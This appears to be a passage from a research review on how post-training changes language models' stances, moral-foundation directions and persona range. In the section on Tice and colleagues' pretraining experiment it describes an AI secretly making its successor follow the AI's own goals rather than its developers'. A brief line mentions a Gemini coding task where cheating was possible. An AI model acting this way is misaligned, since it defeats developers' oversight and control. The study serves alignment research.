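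Du and colleagues tested how post-training affects a model's representations of factual knowledge. They gave models false statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France", then replaced some of the activations with those from a matching true statement about Paris. If the model's answer changed from false to true, the replaced activations carried the relevant knowledge. These activations were in almost the same places in a base model and its post-trained versions. The researchers then transferred activations between models. Those from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and also develops new ones. Testing only transfer from the base model would have missed the evidence for new representations.

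Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the base model's persona vectors on the chat model, but not the reverse. Steering the base model with the chat model's vectors would show whether traits follow the same pattern. For refusal, the type of post-training does affect the direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found across three models that ordinary SFT, SFT with written reasoning and a form of preference training each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and that the three resulting directions differed from one another.

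Post-training left the OLMo 3 base model's trait directions usable, and DPO made the model less responsive to at least two of them. The chat model may also have partly different directions of its own, so the evidence doesn't establish that post-training only changed the strength of existing ones.

### How fine-tuning data sets a model's stances

Researchers who study models' outputs rather than their activations have found that SFT matters most. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on contested questions during post-training. It used four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, drawn from prompts by people in 75 countries. One question is whether to "close the gates and stop immigration".

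At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. These probabilities, averaged over a topic's questions, served as the model's "value" on that topic.

The researchers ran SFT on two popular datasets, neither of which is meant to teach opinions about immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chat models, and Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that a language model wrote. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 0.38, and the model reached that level within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the supportive share by 0.15 and the neutral share by only 0.01. These shifts match the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca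 are supportive.

Some of the early change probably comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. To help the base models answer, the researchers only added the word "Response:" to each question, so a base model's starting stance is hard to interpret. But training the same base model on the two datasets produced different stances, and a general improvement in answering can't explain that difference.

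Preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which seems too strong for some topics. With UltraFeedback, the share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 0.20 under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, and by 0.27 under SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. Both increases are larger than the one SFT on Alpaca produced in support for immigration.

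The researchers suspected that the preference data caused the small effects, because the preferred and rejected replies usually took similar stances and differed in style or length. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supporting reply was always preferred and one in which the opposing reply was always preferred.

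On immigration, PPO left Llama 3 3B's stance almost where SFT had put it. Support was already common after SFT, and DPO raised it by 0.53 when the preference pairs favoured it. When the pairs favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only partway, and opposition did not become its main stance. SimPO raised support by just 0.15.

DPO's asymmetry follows from its mathematics. In theory, the ideal result of DPO training is

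$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after SFT and $r(y)$ measures how strongly the pairs favour reply $y$. Training therefore *multiplies* the probabilities that SFT left. Suppose that 50% of a model's answers support immigration, 45% are neutral and 5% oppose it, and that DPO makes the favoured stance ten times as likely relative to the others. If the pairs favour support, the proportions become 500 : 45 : 5, so 91% of answers are supportive. If they favour opposition, the proportions become 50 : 45 : 50, and opposition reaches only 34%.

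PPO with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model has the same ideal result, so the algorithm alone probably doesn't explain why PPO preserved the SFT stances so well. Bhatia and colleagues found larger drifts when they weakened the penalty, so its strength matters too.

Much larger models may also get most of their behaviour from SFT. In a short update, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones in ethical dilemmas, on harmful requests and in a coding task where cheating was possible. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming that it applies to other model families. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining, because both versions of each model went through pretraining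 and SFT.

### Why SFT matters most in one study and DPO in the other

Bhatia and colleagues' results and those from OLMo 3 could both be true of the same model, because the researchers measured different things. The steering effect $\Delta$ subtracts the score without steering, so changes in the model's default behavior largely cancel out. Bhatia and colleagues measured only the default behavior. In the toy model of rudeness, SFT could move the default from (0, 0) to (−2.5, 0), which would be obvious in the model's replies. DPO could then make the later layers less sensitive to that coordinate. Steering would have less effect, but ordinary replies, already polite, would hardly change.

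The preference data also differed. Nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs match a large model's reply with one from a tiny model, whose answers are likely to be worse in many ways. The pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF seldom differ in stance, so a model can learn little from them about which stance to take on immigration. When Bhatia and colleagues made pairs that did differ in stance, DPO changed the model's stances greatly. How much a training stage changes a value therefore depends on whether its data contains a contrast in that value, as well as on the algorithm.

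Crediting SFT with a value can also be misleading if the value originated in another model's preference training. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat makes models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral replies. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, so SFT on WildChat may partly pass on the effects of that earlier preference training.

Researchers could compare the two directly using OLMo 3's public checkpoints. They could ask each post-trained version the 550 questions and measure both its trait scores without steering and the effects of steering. If the unsteered scores changed mostly at SFT and the steering effects mostly at DPO, that would resolve the apparent disagreement.

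### Changing what a base model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining data, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues only observed pretraining and Bhatia and colleagues did not study it. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

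The main test consisted of 4,174 dilemmas with two options each. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own goals. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which closely followed the recipe for OLMo 3. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option on dilemmas for which the researchers had written matching documents. The post-trained models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

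| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 9% |

The benefit of the good examples survived post-training, even on dilemmas with no matching documents. On those, the rates after post-training were 7% with the good examples and 31% with ordinary text, so memorised answers alone don't explain the benefit.

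The bad examples made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added bad examples only in the last 1% of base training, the harm persisted after post-training, with a rate of 43%. So stories about misbehaving AI systems don't always produce a worse assistant, and their timing seems to matter. Good examples worked well even this late, giving a rate of 9% with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

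General personality followed a different pattern. The researchers used a multiple-choice test of the Big Five traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One question is whether it is acceptable to destroy a business as payback, and the options include hacking its systems and improving one's own services. The base model pretrained with good examples of AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the one pretrained with ordinary text, but their Big Five scores hardly differed. Post-training removed most of the pretraining data's effect on the Dark Triad scores.

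These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that "pretraining sets the persona". Identical post-training made models with different pretraining data much more alike on the traits that most resemble the evil vector in that work, though the differences lasted in the AI dilemmas. Tice and colleagues point out that their post-training safety data mostly covered misuse and toxic content, not deception or power-seeking by AI systems. Pretraining's influence may last longest on subjects that post-training covers least.

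The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because the synthetic documents targeted the dilemmas and had a huge effect on them, while their effect on personality was a by-product and probably easier for post-training to erase. Post-training in this experiment also included no reinforcement learning, and longer or better-targeted post-training might have reduced the effect on the dilemmas too.

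Researchers also can't tell from multiple-choice answers whether the models became alike internally. A model could keep a direction for cruelty from pretraining and still choose the kind answer after post-training, regardless of what its pretraining data contained about AI. Post-training would then have set where the model's usual behaviour lay along a direction that pretraining had supplied. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could check this by measuring each model's default replies along its own evil vector before and after post-training.

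## Whether moral directions keep their geometry

Post-training could change how a model's moral directions relate to one another even if each direction remains usable. For example, a base model might represent betrayal and disobedience as quite different kinds of wrongdoing, while its chat model represents them as almost the same. To detect such a change, researchers need several moral directions from one model, and they often use Moral Foundations Theory to choose those directions.

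The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed moral foundations theory to explain where moral judgements come from and why they vary. It originally proposed five innate foundations. Care concerns suffering and kindness, fairness concerns justice and cheating, loyalty concerns allegiance to a group, authority concerns respect for leaders and traditions, and sanctity concerns purity and degradation. Care and fairness are the *individualising* foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three are the *binding* foundations, because they hold groups together. Conservatives tend to give the binding foundations more weight than liberals do. A rival theory holds that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm.

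### Five directions in seven pairs of models

Yu and colleagues looked for the five foundations in seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and in the chat version of each. They started from a published set of one-sentence scenes that psychologists use in experiments. In one scene about care, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. A language model wrote more scenes in the same style, bringing the total for each foundation to at least 200 scenes, and experts checked them.

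The direction for care is the average activation at the end of the care scenes minus the average at the end of scenes that merely break a convention. The researchers computed a separate direction for each model, layer and foundation, then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. This test is fairly demanding because Reddit posts are very different from one-sentence scenes. The models read only the text of each post, so the chat template probably isn't a confound.

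To measure how well a direction separates posts about care from a baseline group of posts, they used the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far one set of scores has to move, on average, to match the other. For two groups of $n$ posts, one can sort the scores in each group and average the gaps:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert a_{(i)} - b_{(i)} \rvert, \qquad \widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma}$$

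Here $\sigma$ is the typical scatter within the groups, and dividing by it corrects for differences of scale between models. If three care posts score 1, 2 and 6 and three baseline posts score 0, 1 and 2, the gaps between scores of the same rank are 1, 1 and 4, and their average is $W_1 = 2$. The scatter is also 2, so the standardised distance is 1.

All 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations showed some separation, from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the most distinct foundation, with a median of 0.39, and loyalty the least, with 0.24. Base Qwen2.5 7B had the highest average, at 0.59.

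Even that separation is modest. In Qwen2.5 7B, a random post about a moral foundation scored higher than a random baseline post roughly 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The weakest results may also be partly due to the method. For each combination, Yu and colleagues discarded the layers where the moral posts scored below the baseline, then reported the remaining layer with the largest separation. A Wasserstein distance can't be negative, so this search would return a positive number even for a meaningless direction, as long as at least one layer had the expected sign. Running the same search on random directions would show how much of a score like 0.16 comes from the search itself.

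Still, the stronger results are hard to explain that way, and they come from models with no post-training. Pretraining alone seems to give a model usable directions for several kinds of moral concern.

### Different changes in different families

Post-training did not affect these directions consistently. The table shows the change in separation at the base model's best layer and the change in how strongly the directions steered the models' answers to a moral questionnaire.

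| Models | Separation after post-training | Steering after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care rises by 0.35 | Slope rises from 0.41 to 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No foundation changes by more than 0.14 | Stronger |
| Mistral 7B | Sanctity rises by 0.25 | Slope rises from 0.13 to 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five fall, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Two to four times weaker |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Qwen3-30B | Mostly small falls | Two to four times weaker |

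Comparing the models at the base model's best layer favours the base model. Suppose that a base model and its chat model both have a true separation of 0.4 at every layer, and that sampling error spreads the measured values between 0.3 and 0.5. At the base model's best layer, the measured separation will be about 0.5 for the base model and about 0.4 on average for the chat model, so separation will seem to have fallen even though the true value is the same.

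The gains in Llama and Mistral are therefore more convincing than the losses in Qwen, but the losses probably aren't just an artefact. At each model's own best layer, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 usually had lower or similar peaks, while those of Llama and Mistral had higher ones.

Post-training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In base Llama 3.1 8B, a direction was reversed at 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations, meaning that the moral posts scored below the baseline. In the chat model, this happened at 4% of layers, and most of the reversals were for fairness. In the 70B model, the share of reversed layers fell from 25% to 3%.

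A reversal can be a very small effect and need not mean a large rotation. When two groups of posts have nearly the same average score, a slight change can put either one ahead. If post-training raised many weak separations a little, the number of reversals would drop sharply. Still, the result suggests that the chat model represents tidy one-sentence scenes and untidy Reddit posts in more similar ways than the base model does.

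### Compression, shift and rotation

In the toy model of rudeness, the separation score detects compression better than it detects the other changes, because compression moves the groups closer together while the scatter within them stays the same. Yu and colleagues use "compression" in roughly this sense for the Qwen models.

However, a lower score doesn't prove compression. The score measures the posts along a direction derived from the scenes. If that direction turned away from the one along which the posts differ, the score would fall even if the posts stayed equally far apart.

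The score can't detect a shift in the model's default position, because it uses activations on text that other people wrote. It also can't detect an ordinary rotation, because the chat model's own direction would rotate with the two groups and separate them exactly as well as before.

Comparing the base and chat directions by cosine would detect rotation, but Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison, even in their appendices. They give cosines only between a model's moral directions and the entries of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. Their conclusion that post-training "selectively rewired" the moral geometry is therefore based on changes in separation, reversals and steering, and leaves open whether the directions moved.

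In base Llama 3.1 8B, the best-matching autoencoder entries were closest to the directions for fairness and loyalty, but in the chat model they were closest to those for care and sanctity. This difference may reflect post-training. However, the two autoencoders used different sparsity rules and different training text, and only the chat model's text included conversations, so some of the change in ranking could come from the autoencoders.

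*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports cosines between base and chat directions for a different concept, the use of analogy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was at most 0.30 across all pairs of layers. In three Qwen2.5 models, the best-matching pair of layers had a cosine between 0.94 and 0.97, but at the layer where the direction worked best in the chat model, the cosine was only 0.17 to 0.46. So the base and chat versions of each Qwen model share a nearly identical direction, though not necessarily at the layer where the chat model uses it.

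The low cosine for analogy is weak evidence about care or loyalty in Llama 3.1 8B, because truthfulness had nearly the same direction in both versions of the model. It does show that a concept's direction can rotate a long way in a model whose moral directions became better separated.

### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

In the steering tests, the models rated questionnaire items on a scale from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues calculated the average rating from the probabilities the model gave to the five options, $S = \sum_t t\,p(t)$. They shifted the activation along a foundation's direction by $\rho$ times its typical length, with $\rho$ from −0.2 to 0.2, and fitted a straight line to the change in rating. The slope was 1.42 in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the largest positive shift raised the rating by about 0.28 points, compared with 0.08 in the base model.

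In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the rating changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering at this strength lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by at most about two percentage points in the 11 models tested, so the steered models had not simply broken down.

Tam argues that post-training muted the partisan direction in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. If both results hold, post-training can make a model less responsive to one value-laden direction and more responsive to others. However, the steering comparison has some weaknesses.

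The researchers steered each model at its own best layer. In the tests of general knowledge, this was layer 14 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison is fair. But it was layer 31 in base Mistral 7B and layer 11 in the chat version. Steering near the end of a 32-layer model leaves little later processing to affect, so Mistral's twentyfold increase may partly reflect the change of layer.

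Base models also tend to be bad at questionnaires, so steering could look stronger in any chat model simply because it answers them better. That can't explain the Qwen results, where the slopes fell. The likelier problem there is that the chat models may put nearly all their probability on one answer, which leaves the average rating little room to move. Suppose a model chooses only between 4 and 5, and steering multiplies the odds of 5 by about 1.5. If the two answers start out equally likely, the average rating rises by 0.10. If 5 starts at 95%, the same push raises the average by less than 0.02.

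In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues pushed the models from authority towards care and asked for their political views, on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. In the base versions of all three Qwen2.5 models, the push moved the answer towards the liberal end, with slopes between −0.59 and −0.68. The slope was 0.000 in all three chat versions, which suggests that they gave nearly all their probability to one option on this question. Yu and colleagues suggest that preference training suppresses explicit political self-description, which could well explain the fixed answer.

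Answers to this political question moved in the predicted direction in only four of the 14 models. Answers about general values followed the theory more often. The push raised the weight given to benevolence in 11 models and lowered the weight given to tradition in 11, both as predicted. In Mistral 7B, all seven measures, including the political one, moved opposite to the prediction in the base model and as predicted in the chat model.

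Some moral concepts may also have more influence on a chat model than their main direction suggests. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the authority direction had less than a fifth of the effect of steering along the care direction, but steering with the ten autoencoder entries closest to the authority direction had a clear effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training submerged authority and loyalty without erasing them, which resembles the muting view. But attributing this to post-training would require evidence that authority was easier to steer along its main direction in the base model.

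### How the foundations are arranged

How the moral foundations relate to one another is a separate question from how well each one separates posts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied these relations in three base models from the OLMo family. The results don't directly show what post-training does, but they describe the arrangement that it would preserve or change.

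Reblitz-Richardson used six foundations because later versions of the theory add liberty. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral sentences matched for topic, length and structure. The probe's weights gave the foundation's direction. The six directions would nearly coincide if the model represented only whether a text concerns morality, and would be at right angles if it represented the foundations as unrelated subjects.

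The directions for different moral foundations partly overlapped. In the model with about a billion parameters, the average cosine between the directions for two foundations was 0.26, compared with only 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, tested in the same way. The foundations therefore seem to share a component that ordinary concepts lack. That component might represent emotional charge more than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal tend to be upsetting, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two.

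Matching each moral sentence with its own neutral one turns out to be important. Suppose that $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ represent two unrelated concepts and $\mathbf{s}$ represents a shared set of neutral texts, and that all three have length 1 and are at right angles. Subtracting the same $\mathbf{s}$ from both concepts gives

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{s},\ \mathbf{b}-\mathbf{s}) = \frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

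The two directions look related only because they share a baseline. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the poles of the non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. Yu and colleagues' steering directions also share a baseline, the scenes about broken conventions. Steering towards care may therefore partly mean steering away from convention, and could raise scores on other foundations too.

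The shared component formed early. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.34 after 5,000. It then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the foundations became slightly more distinct. Persona vectors also appeared early in OLMo 3, although their directions kept changing for much longer.

The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one cluster and loyalty, authority and sanctity another, but the foundations did not group this way at any layer. The statistical test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/10. The actual p-values ran from 0.40 to 0.80. The predicted division never ranked higher than fourth out of ten at any layer, which is mild evidence against it.

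Reblitz-Richardson calls the pairing of care with sanctity the most consistent pattern, since the two fell in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. The pattern seems weak, because at layer 7 care was slightly closer to fairness, its partner in the theory (cosine 0.26), than to sanctity (0.23).

### How human the arrangement is

Yu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that models represent the foundations "in a manner that aligns with human judgments". Their evidence supports this in one sense, because directions built from the scenes do somewhat better than chance at picking out the posts that people gave the matching label.

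The paper's results don't support the stronger claim that models arrange the foundations as the theory says people do. The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In an appendix, the researchers measured how well the models separated each foundation from the others. Sanctity stood apart from the other four in 12 of the 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care, also in 12 of 14. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in every model, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce the theory's two groups, and note that the groups aren't stable across human cultures either.

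They also take the separate directions as support for the theory over its harm-based rival, but this seems too generous to the theory. Someone who thinks disloyalty is wrong only because it harms people can still agree that stories about deserters differ from stories about muggings, and a model trained on both would presumably represent the difference. Loyalty and authority also nearly merge, which fits poorly with a theory that treats them as distinct.

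Post-training may affect how the moral directions are arranged relative to one another. In three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B), loyalty and authority were the closest pair, and fairness was close to both. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and post-training both reward compliance, which could draw together the concepts of playing fair, standing by one's group and obeying. This is a guess, and directly comparing each moral foundation's direction before and after post-training would make it easier to assess.

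Comparing moral directions between a base model and its chat version would require a baseline for how much the directions vary within one model. When Reblitz-Richardson redrew the training sentences at random and refitted the probes, the new directions typically had a cosine of about 0.8 with the old ones. Directions fitted to a few of the psychologists' original scenes instead had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the earlier ones, in the same base model. A base-chat cosine of 0.8 would therefore not be evidence of rotation, and a low cosine would be informative only if both directions came from the same texts.

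### Choosing between a norm and a preference

None of these measurements shows which value a model favours when two of them conflict. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested one such conflict, between local custom and personal preference, by looking at models' answers but not their activations. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest can either wait for the host to begin or eat while the food is hot. The full test has 318,720 variations, which differ in the people's countries, ages and genders and in who prefers what.

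After post-training, Llama 3.1 8B moved furthest towards allowing the personal preference, and Qwen3 4B moved slightly the same way. Mistral 7B moved furthest towards following the custom, and DeepSeek 7B and OLMo 2 7B also moved that way. In one set of results, the chat version of Llama allowed the preference in 34% of cases, while the chat version of Mistral did so in under 1%.

Part of Mistral's change could come from learning to answer the question. The test randomises the order of the two options, so a base model that always picked the first one would appear to allow the preference half the time. If the chat model then consistently answered in favour of custom, its values would seem to have changed.

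Both studies used the same versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so the models' answers can be compared with the internal measurements. Post-training made moral directions easier to steer in both models and increased the separation of at least one foundation in each, yet the two models' answers shifted in opposite ways. These results are compatible because the choice at the dinner table depends on the model's default leaning without steering, which neither separation nor steering measures.

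Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says Llama's post-training aligns it with human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which might encourage the model to respect what a person wants. Mistral describes its chat model mainly as a fine-tuned version of the base. The researchers treat this only as a correlation, and OLMo 2 contradicts any simple version of it, since its developers also used preference training but the model moved towards custom. As with stances on immigration, the direction of the change probably depends on what the preferred replies contained.

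## Whether the range of characters shrinks

Post-training could narrow a model's range of characters in two ways, either of which could happen without the other. The model might vary less when nobody asks it to play a particular character, or it might become worse at playing other characters on request. In the toy model of rudeness, the first change would cluster the default replies more tightly around their average. With the second, the model would reach only (1, 0) when a user asks it to be rude, whereas its base model reached (3, 0).

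### How much the unprompted model varies

Much of the evidence for a narrower default comes from questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave six base models and their chat versions a standard test of the Big Five traits and a test of self-regulation. Each model answered every item 27 times, under three general system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random the model's word choice is). The chat models' scores varied less across these repeats on all six traits except agreeableness. The size of the drop is unclear, because the paper gives it as 40 to 45% in one place and 60 to 66% in another.

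They also describe the chat models as about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness and 1 lower in neuroticism. The directions are probably right, but these figures are coefficients from a logistic regression that uses the trait scores to predict whether a model is a base or a chat model, so they don't measure the distance between the two groups' averages. The openness coefficient of 1.48 means that one extra standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds that a model is a chat model by $e^{1.48}$, or about 4.4, if the other traits stay the same.

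Some of the drop in variability may also come from answering the test properly, since a base model that answers partly at random gets middling scores that fluctuate. Scores near the end of a scale also have less room to vary, as with the chat models' one-sided political answers. None of the system prompts asked for a character, so the result is not evidence about the second kind of narrowing.

Some uniformity seems to arise before post-training. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compares how people and models judge 270 everyday scenes covering 15 emotions. Each prompt includes the name of the emotion ("and you felt guilt", for instance) and a request to rate the scene from 1 to 11 on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took. Eight finished models rated different scenes of guilt more alike than people did, and their ratings for guilt differed more from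 their ratings for other emotions than people's did.

The researchers repeated the test on six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The model's ratings within an emotion varied less than people's at every stage, including late pretraining. The distance between emotions started below the human level and grew most during midtraining, a late part of base training that uses a lot of reasoning data. The post-training stages (SFT, DPO and RLVR) hardly changed either measure, but they did concentrate the model's probability on fewer points of the scale.

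The early uniformity could be an artifact of how the ratings were measured. The researchers calculated them from the model's probabilities for the 11 points, to avoid penalising base models for badly formatted answers. If a checkpoint spreads its probability almost evenly, the average rating for any scene will be close to 6, and all the scenes will look alike. But that wouldn't explain why the later stages changed so little, and the result is a good reason not to attribute every kind of sameness in a chat model to post-training.

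### Predicting what people do

A model with a narrow range of characters should also be worse at predicting people, who differ a lot. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to show whether each is an English word. The model reads the transcript and assigns a probability to each key the participant pressed.

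The score is the average negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(\text{the person's response})$, so lower is better. Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families nearly always score better than their post-trained versions. The gap averaged 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small by the usual conventions but very consistent. The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

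Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models scored worse and also guessed people's choices right less often, so the models' most probable answers must have changed, not just their confidence. Overconfidence alone would worsen the score without changing how often a model guesses right. For example, if 70% of people choose option A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average score of 0.61. A model that gives A a probability of 0.95 has a worse score, 0.93, but would guess right equally often because A is still its most probable answer.

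Post-training made predictions worse in every domain, and most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics, which studies how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model picks up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, and would mean that part of the lost "human-likeness" is a loss of human mistakes. Further training can also improve predictions. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on transcripts from an earlier version of the collection, predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments that were not in its training data.

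The transcripts contain each participant's earlier responses, which prompt the model to continue as a particular person. The result is therefore slight evidence that the chat models are less able to play other people, as well as that their default responses are less varied.

### Questionnaire scores and ordinary replies

A model's description of itself can change without a matching change in how it treats users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared the two in four pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They measured self-description with standard questionnaires on values and personality. To measure behaviour, they took 104 real questions from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five possible replies, and calculated the probability each model assigned to those replies. In earlier research,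 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking, and the researchers had used these ratings to link replies to particular values and traits.

After post-training, questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and nature) and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the realistic replies, the same scores rose in seven cases and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Post-training still changed the replies, and it did so in similar ways across all four pairs (the average cosine between two models' changes across ten values was 0.78). But within a model, the changes in replies bore little resemblance to the changes on the questionnaire (average cosine −0.10).

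The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. The item "It's very important to them to help the people around them" makes the value being measured obvious. Song and colleagues rewrote such items to be less obvious, for instance by describing someone whom friends call first when they are stranded at the airport. With the original wording, the value behind an item explained 42% of the variance in the base models' scores and 61% in the chat models'. With the new wording, it explained about 45% in both. Chat models may therefore have become more consistent mainly at recognising what a question is about. The same test on the Big Five questionnaire showed no clear pattern, so this explanation may not apply to Han and colleagues' results, which came from a Big Five test.

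Han and colleagues compared their questionnaire results with the behaviour of 12 chat models on tasks testing risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Lower variability on a personality test is therefore weak evidence that a chat model behaves more uniformly.

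### How strongly a persona changes an answer

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chat models can still play other people. It covers 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and taste in hobbies, and compares seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contains one statement about a person, such as "You accept moderate risk", followed by a situation and two options, A and B. Both models in a pair receive the same plain-text prompt with four worked examples, which removes most of the problems with templates.

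The effect of an attribute is the change in the log odds of the answer when one statement replaces another:

$$z(P) = \log \frac{p(A \mid P)}{p(B \mid P)}, \qquad d = z(P_1) - z(P_2)$$

Suppose option A is to join a start-up. A base model chooses it 60% of the time for a persona who enjoys risk and 50% of the time for one who avoids it. The log odds are about 0.4 and 0, and the difference, 0.4, is the effect of risk tolerance. After post-training, the figures are 77% and 50%, and the effect is 1.2. The *gain* is the ratio of the new effect to the old one, in this case 3.

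*Shared scaling* is the hypothesis that one gain fits every attribute. Suppose that gender also had an effect of 0.4 in the base model but has an effect of only 0.2 in the chat model, a gain of 0.5. If $x$ stands for the old effects and $y$ for the new ones, the single gain with the smallest squared error is

$$g = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{0.4 \times 1.2 + 0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} = 1.75.$$

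The single multiplier predicts an effect of 0.7 for both attributes, which is 0.5 too low for risk and 0.5 too high for gender, so the total squared error is 0.5. Predicting no change would give an error of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so the single multiplier leaves 74% of that error. It would have left no error if both effects had tripled.

The average size of the real effects after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base level across the seven pairs, so every model kept at least about three quarters of its response to personas. The changes also varied by attribute. In OLMo 3, SFT strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender shrank in all three tasks (opinions, decisions and social judgements). The demonstrations might discourage answers that depend on gender, but Zhou and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

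This unevenness is partly predictable. Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate gain to each combination on 181 questions, then tested the gains on 45 new ones, because extra gains always improve the fit to the original questions. Separate gains reliably beat shared scaling in OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5, but the improvement was modest. In OLMo 3, they removed 8% of the squared error left by shared scaling. Gains fitted to one model were almost useless when applied to another, so post-training does not seem to favour the same characters in every model.

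### Uneven changes in SFT and even ones in DPO

Zhou and colleagues measured the effects in three models after each stage of post-training. The table shows the error left after applying the best single multiplier, as a share of the error from predicting no change.

| Model | Base model to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo 3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

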